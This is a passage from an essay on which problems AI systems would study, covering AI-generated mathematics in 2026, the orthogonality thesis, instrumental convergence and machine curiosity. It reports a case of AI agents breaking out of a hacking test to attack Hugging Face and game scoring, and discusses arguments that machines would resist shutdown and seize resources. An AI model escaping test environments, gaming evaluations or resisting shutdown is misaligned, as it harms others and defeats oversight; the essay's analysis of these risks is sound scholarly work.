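When a problem needs less of one input, the others make up more of the total. Suppose an expert needs 5 units of time to check an answer to either of the invented problems. If thinking adds little to the total, A now requires 14.01 units and scores about 3.6, while B requires 5.4 units and scores about 1.5, so A ranks first again. If a computer can do nearly all of the checking for B, B moves back ahead of A. A machine with human values would therefore prefer problems whose answers are easy to verify, at least while people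 had to do the rest of the checking by hand.

How easily a solution can be checked already affects which problems AI systems get. The research group Epoch AI tests AI systems on a collection of unsolved problems that, according to its *About FrontierMath*, includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify. This lets the group test many systems without anyone reading their proofs. This requirement also excludes every question whose answer would be a new concept or a better explanation, because no program can check whether an explanation is good.

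Making a proof understandable is harder than checking it. Mathematicians interviewed by NPR in September believed that the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, a Fields medallist, found it very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The October manuscripts vary in quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, whereas Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better.

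At a Stanford meeting in the spring, Tao had argued that the right measure of a proof is whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. He called getting to that point "proof digestion" and complained that mathematicians have too little incentive to do it. At the same meeting, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that people might soon outsource thinking but could not outsource understanding, as The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports. A machine could still help a good deal by writing shorter proofs and answering questions about them. Some machine time might then be better spent explaining old results than finding new ones.

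People also have to decide which results matter. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of them had a Lean proof. This is a small sample judged by one expert, but if his judgment is typical, a large part of the release answers questions that specialists cared little about.

The usual signs of importance don't help much with such questions. Epoch AI's lowest grade, "moderately interesting", requires that a problem be at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. This is a sensible way to keep out trivia, but it also excludes any problem that nobody has ever worked on, however valuable the answer might be. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist at the Swiss university EPFL, thinks that a problem's importance eventually shows in the new research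 it leads to and in how its proof helps people understand other problems. By that standard nobody can yet rank the October results, and the ranking will depend partly on how many people have time to read them.

### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Tao (2026) announced it and invited others to sign, and more than 8,000 mathematicians have done so. The letter describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. A company that uses a famous problem to test its model gets what it wants when the model produces a correct answer, but the mathematicians wanted what people would have learned while working it out.

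The letter also argues that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts can do harm as well as bring little benefit. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes its warning that this could "destroy fertile ground". The letter says companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. The signatories also fear for the way people pass mathematics on, since students develop their skills on problems, and new ideas need people willing to work them into the rest of the subject. They think AI could speed up genuine understanding, but that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control it.

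If they are right, part of the value of an open problem lies in what people learn while working on it, and a finished answer may destroy that part. The value in the priority formula is therefore not fixed. A machine with exactly human values might leave a problem to a research group that was close to solving it, or offer a hint instead of a proof. Navier–Stokes seems to have been such a case, because according to Hairer everyone agreed that it would be the next prize problem to be solved. But hardly anyone would want a machine to withhold a cure for a disease so that biologists could find it themselves.

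The unit-distance result counts against the strongest version of the letter's argument. A machine found the counterexample, and within a week people had used its method on something else, so a machine's answer can open up a subject. The argument also has less force for people who only want to use a result. The October release includes a claimed bound on the number of steps needed to multiply large tables of numbers, which would lower the exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. This operation takes up much of the world's computing. The new method is not yet practical, but if it becomes so, engineers will benefit even if they can't follow the proof.

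In a September comment quoted by Willison (2026), Tao also worried that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. Researchers may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. Something similar happened before the October release, when mathematicians who had heard the rumours hurried to publish their own AI-assisted work first. One company's access to abundant AI reasoning can therefore change what people study as well as what machines do.

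OpenAI replied to the letter by announcing an advisory group of mathematicians. The group, AGMAI, says that OpenAI had approached some of its members about an external board, and that they set up an independent body instead. Its nine members are unpaid and include Hairer, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI made clear that the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

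On 29 September the group published recommendations asking all AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing time behind a result, to supply references and formal proofs where possible, and to pay for work on understanding the results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that the group told companies not to turn breakthroughs into marketing exercises. Full prompts would help outsiders see how a company had selected its problems and how much of each question came from a person. OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results, but not the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

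The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that only they can use. It feared a two-tier system in which the companies advance faster than everyone else. OpenAI refused, saying it needs such tests to develop tools for mathematics and the other sciences. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, went further, calling the October release a demonstration of power and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Others were delighted, including the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas, who said that the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

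Later in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that the relative merits of different kinds of mathematical work are changing rapidly, and recommends that universities change what they reward. It proposes more support for exposition, curated collections of results and libraries of formal proofs, and suggests that departments start by changing how they hire and review staff.

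## How different goals would change what a machine studies

So far we have assumed that the machine shares human values and ranks problems differently only because some are easier for it. This section supposes that it wants something else. Bostrom argues in "The Superintelligent Will" that a mind able to master all of physics might devote itself to counting sand, although many people doubt that a very intelligent machine could have such a pointless goal.

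### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. Such skill can serve any end. For example, a chemist who knows how to keep poison out of a reservoir also knows how to put it in. So nobody can infer an agent's goals from how well it reasons. In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

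The thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A machine that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that a highly intelligent agent would come to believe that some things are good, and that this belief would move it to act. The objection fails if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone without a desire. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire might override them, or an agent might become extremely intelligent without forming them. Engineers might also build a machine so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

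The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. To predict what he will do, we need to know his goals and his skill, but not whether his goals are reasonable.

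The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. It does not imply that anyone is likely to build a machine that counts sand, or that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose. Separately, Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, than one with human-like values. That is plausible if engineers write the goal into the machine directly. It is less obvious for present AI systems, which acquire their tendencies from large amounts of text and further training.

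Bostrom also warns against judging the range of possible minds by the range of human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical in design. An intelligent alien would probably differ from both much more. But it might well care about food, injury or its young because it would have evolved, while a machine need not care about any of these.

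### Instrumental convergence

Agents with very different final goals may still pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It could play better with more computers and electricity, so it has a reason to acquire them. Improving how it learns would help in every later game, so it also has a reason to redesign itself. But a careless change might alter its goal, and it would then spend the rest of its existence on something it does not now want. To avoid this, it needs to understand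 its own workings in detail before changing them. Omohundro concludes that virtually every such system will have a strong drive to model itself.

He also expects these machines to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up petrol without ending up better off. Other agents can exploit such a person. A machine that examines its own design could find the flaw before anyone took advantage of it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) extends this idea, predicting that such systems will become more rational as they acquire resources.

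Bostrom makes a similar case but adds more qualifications. He lists five instrumental goals that many agents would share: to survive, to keep their present final goals, to think better, to have better technology and to acquire resources. None of these is useful in every situation. For instance, removing every inconsistency takes effort, and an agent that never bets has little to fear from a bookmaker who could exploit its inconsistencies. Even intelligence can stop being useful. The larva of a sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

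Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the existing arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and try to state them mathematically. Real systems now provide some evidence too. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test that included tasks they could not complete legitimately. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said later that the agents also worked to improve their internet access and other general capabilities without a definite plan for how these would help them cheat.

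That is the pattern Omohundro predicted, though it is a single incident. The agents had also learned from human writing, in which people often gather resources before they know what they will need, so we may learn little from this behaviour about minds with a different origin.

### What two machines would study

Bostrom and Omohundro wrote mainly about what such machines would do, but their argument also applies to what the machines would study. An agent that needs resources and technology has a reason to learn physics and engineering. One that wants to think better has a reason to study computing, mathematics and its own design. An agent also needs to understand anyone who might switch it off, and any other machine that might compete with it, if it is to survive.

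Two machines with the same computers but different goals might be hard to tell apart for the first few months. One could be trying to count the exact number of grains of sand on Boracay, and the other to add as many years as possible to human lives. Both would look for faults in their own programs, work on faster algorithms, better chips and cheaper power, and study the people who run the data centre.

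A machine built to count the grains of sand on a beach would need to study tides and erosion, because waves add and remove grains during the count. It would have to decide how small a grain can be before it is dust. It would also study tourists, because they carry sand away in their shoes. A machine with a medical goal would study the same tourists' arteries. Both machines would use physics, but the first would need to know how wet sand moves and the second how proteins fold.

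They separate because the same fact is worth different amounts to them. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information:

value of information = expected result of the best choice with the information − expected result of the best choice without it

Suppose the longevity machine can develop only one of two drugs. Drug P will certainly add 10 million years of life. Drug Q has a 20% chance of adding 40 million years and will otherwise add none, so its expected gain is 8 million. Without more information, the machine chooses P. Now suppose a study could reveal in advance whether Q works. The machine would choose Q if it does and P if it does not, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 million years. The study is therefore worth 6 million expected years to this machine. It is worth nothing to the sand-counter, because no result would change how it counts. A study that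 showed how to halve the electricity a chip uses would probably be worth something to both.

How long two machines with different goals would study the same things depends on their circumstances. A machine that had only a few days to count grains of sand would skip chip design and start counting. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Human companies already design chips and sell them to anyone who can pay, so two machines in today's economy might leave that research to others and begin studying different things almost at once. They would study the same things longest if they had overtaken human engineers and had plenty of time.

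The sand-counter might not stop once it had an answer. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine might continue indefinitely if it had no better use for its resources. The sand-counter could likewise return to chip design to improve its recounts.

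Human engineers and computer scientists already do much of the research that the two machines would share. The machines might not study some other subjects that humans do. Neither has an obvious reason to study dinosaurs or medieval poetry, unless it is also curious about them for their own sake.

### Minsky's common ideas

Another reason to expect some overlap is that different minds may come up with the same ideas. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could converse with intelligent aliens who were willing to cooperate. He reasoned that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to break hard problems into easier ones.

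Minsky also thought that certain simple ideas have no close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the few thousand simplest Turing machines, which are minimal computers that follow a short list of rules. Some stopped, many erased their data and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all performed a form of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that a mind that develops by trying simple processes first will find ordinary arithmetic long before it finds any alternative.

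As a test, he suggested trying to invent a number system without the number 4. If 2 plus 2 is 5, then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9. Anyone who keeps repairing the system eventually ends up with ordinary arithmetic, but with the numbers renamed.

Minsky admitted that his arguments were very weak. A few thousand tiny programs are a small sample, and engineers do not train today's AI systems by trying programs in order of size. Still, a machine that could build a spaceship would probably have some use for arithmetic.

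Minds can share ideas without sharing interests, just as an auditor and an embezzler use the same arithmetic for different ends. Minsky once suggested that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build computers for the task. In his 1985 essay, he acknowledged that his reasons for expecting minds to share ideas might apply only to a mind's early development, while it is still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. After that, people might be unable to sympathise with what it considered important. His argument therefore supports much the same prediction as instrumental convergence, that very different minds would have much in common at first but possibly little later.

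### Concerns inherited from human writing

A real machine's goals will depend on how people make it, so they will not be a random selection from all possible goals. Bostrom considers a digital copy of a particular human brain. It might start with that person's motives and keep some as it became more intelligent, though he warns that the copying or later improvements could easily corrupt them.

A similar argument applies to large language models, AI systems that learn from vast quantities of text. People wrote most of that text, mainly about things that matter to people. To predict how a letter from a worried parent continues, a model has to learn something about what worries parents. If it develops its own concerns, they are therefore more likely to resemble human ones than to involve counting the sand on Boracay. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a sand-counting mind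 could be possible but unlikely to result from training on human writing.

Of the arguments that machines would share human concerns, the most relevant to the systems companies are building now is that they learn from human writing. But a system can learn to predict a concern without having it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Human writing also records the motives of both swindlers and nurses. Which of these motives guide the system's behaviour depends partly on later training, when developers reward some kinds of answer and discourage others.

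In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes two ways an AI's resemblance to humans could mislead people. An AI might imitate people well enough to be very effective in the world while understanding little, and reveal this only through an occasional strange mistake. Or it might understand almost everything, including how brains work, but have no access to what it is like to be human. Either kind of AI might choose the same problems as we do in ordinary situations but different ones in unfamiliar situations. Testing what present models choose can provide some evidence about this, but mostly for ordinary situations.

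A machine that inherited human concerns might also neglect the same problems humans do. For example, if a system learned biologists' interests from the literature on human genes, it could easily propose more work on the few genes they already favour.

### Whether a better reasoner would discover what matters

Some philosophers think that there are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone happens to want. If so, a machine that reasons better than people might discover them, abandon a goal such as counting grains of sand, and work on something worthwhile. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström sets out three conditions for this. There must be an objectively true morality (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that has learned it must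 be compelled to act on it (moral internalism). Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute every part of it, and he is sceptical too, though he thinks it has some chance of being true.

Even if it is true, the machine's concerns might not become more like ours. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which pleasure turns out to be the only thing of value. A machine that acted on this truth would try to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that optimum, so the machine would have a reason to convert them too. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested leaving the Milky Way to people and using nearly all the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

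Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different difficulty in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They break the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity into two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon are willing to accept both, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. People expect to lose control because they imagine a mind with general intelligence like their own, but more of it. Such a mind could ask whether its goals were worth pursuing, as people sometimes do. The second premise is convincing only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal.

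Müller and Cannon accept that purely instrumental intelligence, which only finds means to a given goal, could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, but they doubt that it could threaten humanity's survival. A chess program plays better than any human, but it can reason only about the board. To become a threat on that scale, it would have to start reasoning about electricity, off switches and people. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can step back like the general would not also examine its own goals.

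Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about such a machine expect it to realise that it cannot win if it is turned off, and that it might improve its chances by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or by killing everyone. They do not expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the machine could have the earlier thoughts but not this one.

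Häggström replies that the machine can consider all of these thoughts without having to accept them. A very intelligent machine is less likely than a stupid one to believe that the moon is green cheese, because the claim is false. Whether it accepts that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false whenever the killing doesn't affect the number of wins. If it means "reduces the amount of pleasure in the world", the machine can agree and carry on, since it cares only about Go. Planning a robbery and thinking about ethics can both serve a goal, so Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

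Häggström also expects a machine that examined its goal to keep it in most cases, because it could judge another goal only by the one it already has. A machine that wants paperclips would ask whether switching to protecting ecosystems would lead to more paperclips, and normally it would not. Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine agrees to care about ecosystems instead. If the first machine agrees, the stronger one will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

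The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not recognise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this had never had making paperclips as its final goal. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He concedes that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which the moral realist denies.

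Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to outwit humanity could think about ethics, but they do not show that doing so would change its goals. Their objection is stronger against a machine that has no single clear goal. If a machine has several half-formed aims, it can judge each aim by the others, and reflection might strengthen one at the expense of the rest, as it does in people.

A future machine's goals might change for a while and then settle. Häggström, who credits the idea to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, asks how many different goals they could settle on. The orthogonality thesis suggests that almost any goal could be stable, while the Moral Realism Tall Order suggests that only one is. If the number is somewhere in between, designers could not make just any goal last, but they could try to start the machine close enough to a good stable goal that it would settle there.

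Ethics could be a subject that machines with different goals share. A machine whose goal was to win at Go might become a great expert on ethics because that helped it predict its opponents, much as an atheist can spend a career on theology. A machine that wanted to do what is right would also study ethics, probably sooner, because it would need some answers before it could tell which other problems deserved its time.

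### Stating human concerns to a more capable mind

Even if a machine wanted only to serve people's concerns, people would still have to tell it what those are. Conitzer doubts that they could do this well if the machine were as far beyond them as they are beyond ants. It would have options that nobody had imagined and that human concepts fitted badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer reverses the roles. He writes seven short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants want in the ants' own terms.

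In the opening memoir, the humans work hard at building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. They never develop a theory of disease, because ants have no such concept, so they do not know what to do when the ants begin to die in large numbers. In another memoir, the humans are free to act as they like but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so that they can release the animals beside the ants and then kill them. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they cannot understand what a farm is.

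Some of the memoirs separate what the humans may study from what they may do. In one, they study freely and identify a fungus that is killing the ants, but they keep helping only in the old ways, and many colonies collapse. In another, they may give the ants information but not intervene, and they cannot explain infection to an ant. Elsewhere they may intervene, but only with actions an ant would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal drug, and the fungus eventually spreads anyway. In each case, the humans know enough to help the ants more than they do.

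Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. In one memoir, the ants' way of life is sacred and humans may not change it, but they may use everything else. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect ant hills on Earth from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides, after some controversy, that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer is not sure that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that understood relativity would have to be very different from real ants.

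Unlike ants, people can at least ask a machine to do what they would want if they knew more. But this is the instruction the Council is trying to follow, and it leaves the important decisions to the Council. Conitzer suggests that if there are moral facts, people might be more comfortable leaving those decisions to a superintelligence. It would be more likely than they are to discover the right answer, though they might still dislike that answer.

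The comparison with ants may also exaggerate the gap. Conitzer considers whether people, with a lot of effort and some help from AI, could understand enough to contribute usefully to decisions. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human minds are already near the limit of intelligence, but sees no reason to be confident of it. He cites quantum physics, which still has no good intuitive explanation a century after it was first developed, as evidence that some things may be beyond people.

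People don't always need to understand a solution to ask for it. A patient with malaria can ask for a cure without knowing how the drug works, and can tell afterwards whether the fever has gone. The ants in the opening memoir would have done better to ask to stay alive than to ask for bridges. Such requests work when people can recognise the result they want, but they are less useful when a machine offers something people have no word for, as when the humans offer the ants a journey at nearly the speed of light.

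## Whether a machine would be curious for its own sake

Most people who read about dinosaurs have no use for what they learn and read out of curiosity. A machine whose only goal was to count sand would have no reason to study dinosaurs, but one that had discovery among its final goals might spend years on them. Designers can reward a machine for discoveries themselves, or give it some other goal and let it learn whatever that goal requires. These designs would produce different research agendas, and people disagree about which one advanced machines will resemble.

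### Reward for compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes a machine that rewards itself for learning. It starts from the idea that explaining data means compressing it. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is short, and anyone who knows it can record the paths of many falling apples in far fewer symbols than a list of their positions would take. Einstein's general relativity compressed the record further by accounting for small deviations from Newton's predictions.

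Schmidhuber's machine stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces the record. It earns a curiosity reward, r, when it finds one:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the history of observations, p_old and p_new are the machine's programs before and after it learns, and C is the length in bits of a program that reproduces the history. The machine has to test both programs on the same history because a longer history usually takes more bits to store. If it compared today's total with yesterday's, it would seem to be getting worse even while it was learning.

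Suppose a machine's history is a million binary digits. At first the machine sees no pattern and stores the digits as they are, which takes about 1,000,000 bits. Then it notices that the same block of 1,000 digits keeps repeating, and it writes a 1,200-bit program that reproduces them all. Its reward is 998,800, the number of bits saved. Looking at the digits again the next day earns it nothing, because there are no more bits to save. If the digits had come from coin tosses, the program would almost certainly have stayed at about a million bits however long the machine studied them, and the machine would have earned no reward.

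The machine is interested only in patterns it has not found yet but can find. It therefore becomes bored both in a dark room, where it can already predict everything it will see, and in front of a screen of white noise, where its predictions will never improve.

Which patterns these are depends on the machine. The digits of pi look random to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, so it would find them as dull as noise. A program that searched for rules could discover a short one that generates all of them. Schmidhuber similarly explains why people who have studied the principles of Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than others do. A machine with much greater abilities than ours would therefore be curious about different things even if its curiosity worked exactly like ours. It would soon lose interest in some subjects that human scientists still study, and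 it might be fascinated by data that look random to us.

A machine driven only by curiosity might also neglect useful work. Suppose it is already 99% sure that a drug is effective, but doctors will not prescribe the drug without a trial. The trial would save lives but teach the machine almost nothing, so it might instead work on a theorem that has no applications but could teach it a great deal. Schmidhuber does not suggest that curiosity should be a machine's only motive. In his scheme, the machine can add its curiosity reward to an external reward for doing what its teachers want, so its choice between the trial and the theorem would depend on the relative size of the two rewards.

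Schmidhuber thinks people have the same drive. He learned to juggle three balls after 25, and saw an "idiotic grin" on his face in the mirror whenever he improved. He calls such evidence anecdotal and proposes experiments to test whether people feel most rewarded when their predictions are improving fastest. Some better evidence comes from eye movements, since a related measure of surprise accounts for certain patterns of human visual attention better than some earlier measures.

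### The noise problem

Schmidhuber's first curious systems, in 1990, earned rewards in proportion to their prediction errors. He had assumed that a machine would improve wherever its errors were large. A machine can learn to predict a ball that bounces oddly, but it is as likely to be wrong about a fair coin's millionth toss as its first, so it would keep earning rewards for watching the coin forever. If such a machine had to choose between a library and a screen of random dots, it would watch the dots. The same thing can happen with data that is not random but is too complicated for the machine, which keeps making errors and earning rewards without learning anything.

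In 1991 he changed the reward to the improvement in the machine's predictions. He added a model that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise caused errors that varied widely, but it hardly changed the predictor in the long run. Once the added model learned this, the machine no longer had a reason to watch noise. A 1995 version used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each observation shifted the machine's probabilities.

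This solves the problem of the coin, but the machine still can't tell in advance which puzzles it will be able to solve. It has to judge from experience, and it gives up on data that seems likely to stay incompressible or to take more effort to understand than something else would. A conjecture looks much like noise during ten years of failed attempts to settle it. A machine of this kind might therefore abandon some capacity-limited problems too early, unless it expected a large enough reward at the end to justify the wait.

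### Inquiry as a means

A machine that doesn't value discovery for its own sake can still decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information. In the earlier example of drugs P and Q, learning in advance whether Q worked was worth 6 million expected years of life to the longevity machine and nothing to the sand-counter. If Q could have added at most 8 million years, less than the 10 million that P was certain to add, the study would have been worth nothing to the longevity machine either, because it would have chosen P whatever the study found. A machine that pursued compression progress would ignore the years of life. It would run the study if it expected to learn something from the results, and skip it if it had already seen a thousand similar ones.

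Calculating the value of information can also make a machine try new things. For example, a machine might have two levers that each give a fixed reward per pull. Lever A gives 5. Lever B gives either 8, with probability 0.25, or 1, and the machine can find out which only by pulling it. B's average reward is 2.75, so a machine with a single pull should choose A. With 100 pulls, it should try B first. That first pull gives 2.25 less than A on average, but there is a 0.25 chance that B will give 3 more than A on each of the other 99 pulls, an average gain of 74.25. If B turns out to give 1, the machine should never pull it again. Decision theorists call this balance between trying options and using the best one found so far the exploration–exploitation trade-off.

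Eventually, exploiting what is already known becomes more worthwhile than exploring further. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, give an example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once it no longer expected to find a noticeably better cheesecake, it would turn all the other galaxies into copies of the best one and eat those until the end of time. It would know that a human would get bored, but would have no reason to care.

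A machine that does research only to serve other goals can therefore stop while most of the universe is still unexplored. A machine that valued compression progress would have lost interest in cheesecake long before then, but would keep studying other things as long as it could find patterns.

### Whether capable minds would all be curious

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have to investigate new things to find facts it needed, but would not have to enjoy investigating. In humans, curiosity comes with a desire for the answer, pleasure in getting it, and approval of the whole process. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as one way to get a mind to gather useful information, and they think a superintelligence would most likely calculate the value of information instead.

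One difficulty with their view is that nobody can calculate the benefit of a discovery they do not foresee. A person who digs up an odd patch of soil, just to see what is there, may find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could learn from many such cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and adopt a policy. It might always investigate strange squawking from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging took little effort. This seems right, and it applies to science too. A machine that had noticed how often genes such as HSP70 turn out to matter for unforeseen reasons could spend some of its time on genes with no known use.

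Some argue that human curiosity is a poor guide to what is worth learning. People were long satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning, and students today often find the physics of lightning boring, though it is much more useful. Evolution has had no time to adapt our sense of wonder to modern science. A machine that could predict which knowledge would be useful would not need to find it exciting.

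Yudkowsky and Soares think no one could persuade such a machine to become curious by describing how pleasant curiosity is. They compare the offer to a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Drivers open car doors to get in and out, and the drug would not help them with their shopping. It might even hinder them, if they became addicted to opening and closing the door. Similarly, a machine that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes would turn down happiness because it would end up with fewer cubes, much as Häggström's paperclip machine would turn down ecosystems. It would refuse even if it knew that its altered self would be glad of the change.

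The reasoning in the titanium example also applies to a machine that already has discovery as a final goal, which would have the same reason to refuse a change that left it with fewer discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many machines with a basic curiosity drive would replace it with a more efficient calculation if they could, but they make an exception for machines that prefer exploration for its own sake. They give a good reason to think that an uncurious machine would stay uncurious, but they do not show that a curious one would stop being curious. Whether a machine would be curious therefore depends heavily on what it acquires during training.

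They concede that large language models may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI rewarded early on for exploring its environment might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They are more confident that these instincts would not closely resemble human curiosity than that an AI would have none.

Schmidhuber argues that designers should build curiosity into a machine from the start, so that it doesn't have to learn from scratch that exploring helps. He accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would find out for itself whether exploring was useful. But a real machine can perform only so many operations per second, and it may have to act for a long time before it receives any external reward to learn from. He cites experiments in which a curiosity reward helped machines collect external rewards faster. He sets aside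 the possibility that curiosity might do harm.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Schmidhuber's argument is about machines with limited computing power, while the machine Yudkowsky and Soares imagine is powerful enough to do without built-in curiosity. But the powerful machine may have developed from a limited one. If its developers rewarded exploration when it was weak, and it came to value exploration for its own sake, it might keep that value after it no longer needed built-in curiosity.

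### What curious machines would study

Schmidhuber has often predicted what curious machines would do with their freedom. In his Scientific American essay *Falling Walls* (2017), he expects some of them to remain fascinated by life, at least until they fully understand it, but most to be more interested in space, where there is far more energy and material. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says the machines would first study life and the civilisation that produced them, to understand their own origins. Once they understood these, they would lose interest, and other AIs would become their most interesting sources of information.

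The loss of interest follows from Schmidhuber's theory, since data that a machine can no longer compress gives it no reward. The attraction of other AIs follows less directly. Other AIs would be complicated and would keep changing, so there would always be something new to learn about them. But if a rival were much cleverer than the machine observing it, the observer might find its behaviour as hard to predict as noise, and as dull. Schmidhuber also supports the prediction that AIs would attract each other's interest with a comparison in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, where he observes that politicians are mostly interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs.

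Schmidhuber finds this reassuring. People do not try to kill all ants just because they are cleverer than ants, and he expects humans to have some "protection through lack of interest". However, builders destroy ants' nests without having anything against ants, and Schmidhuber also predicts that self-replicating robot factories will transform the whole solar system. Lack of interest would protect people only as long as they were not in the way of something the machines wanted.

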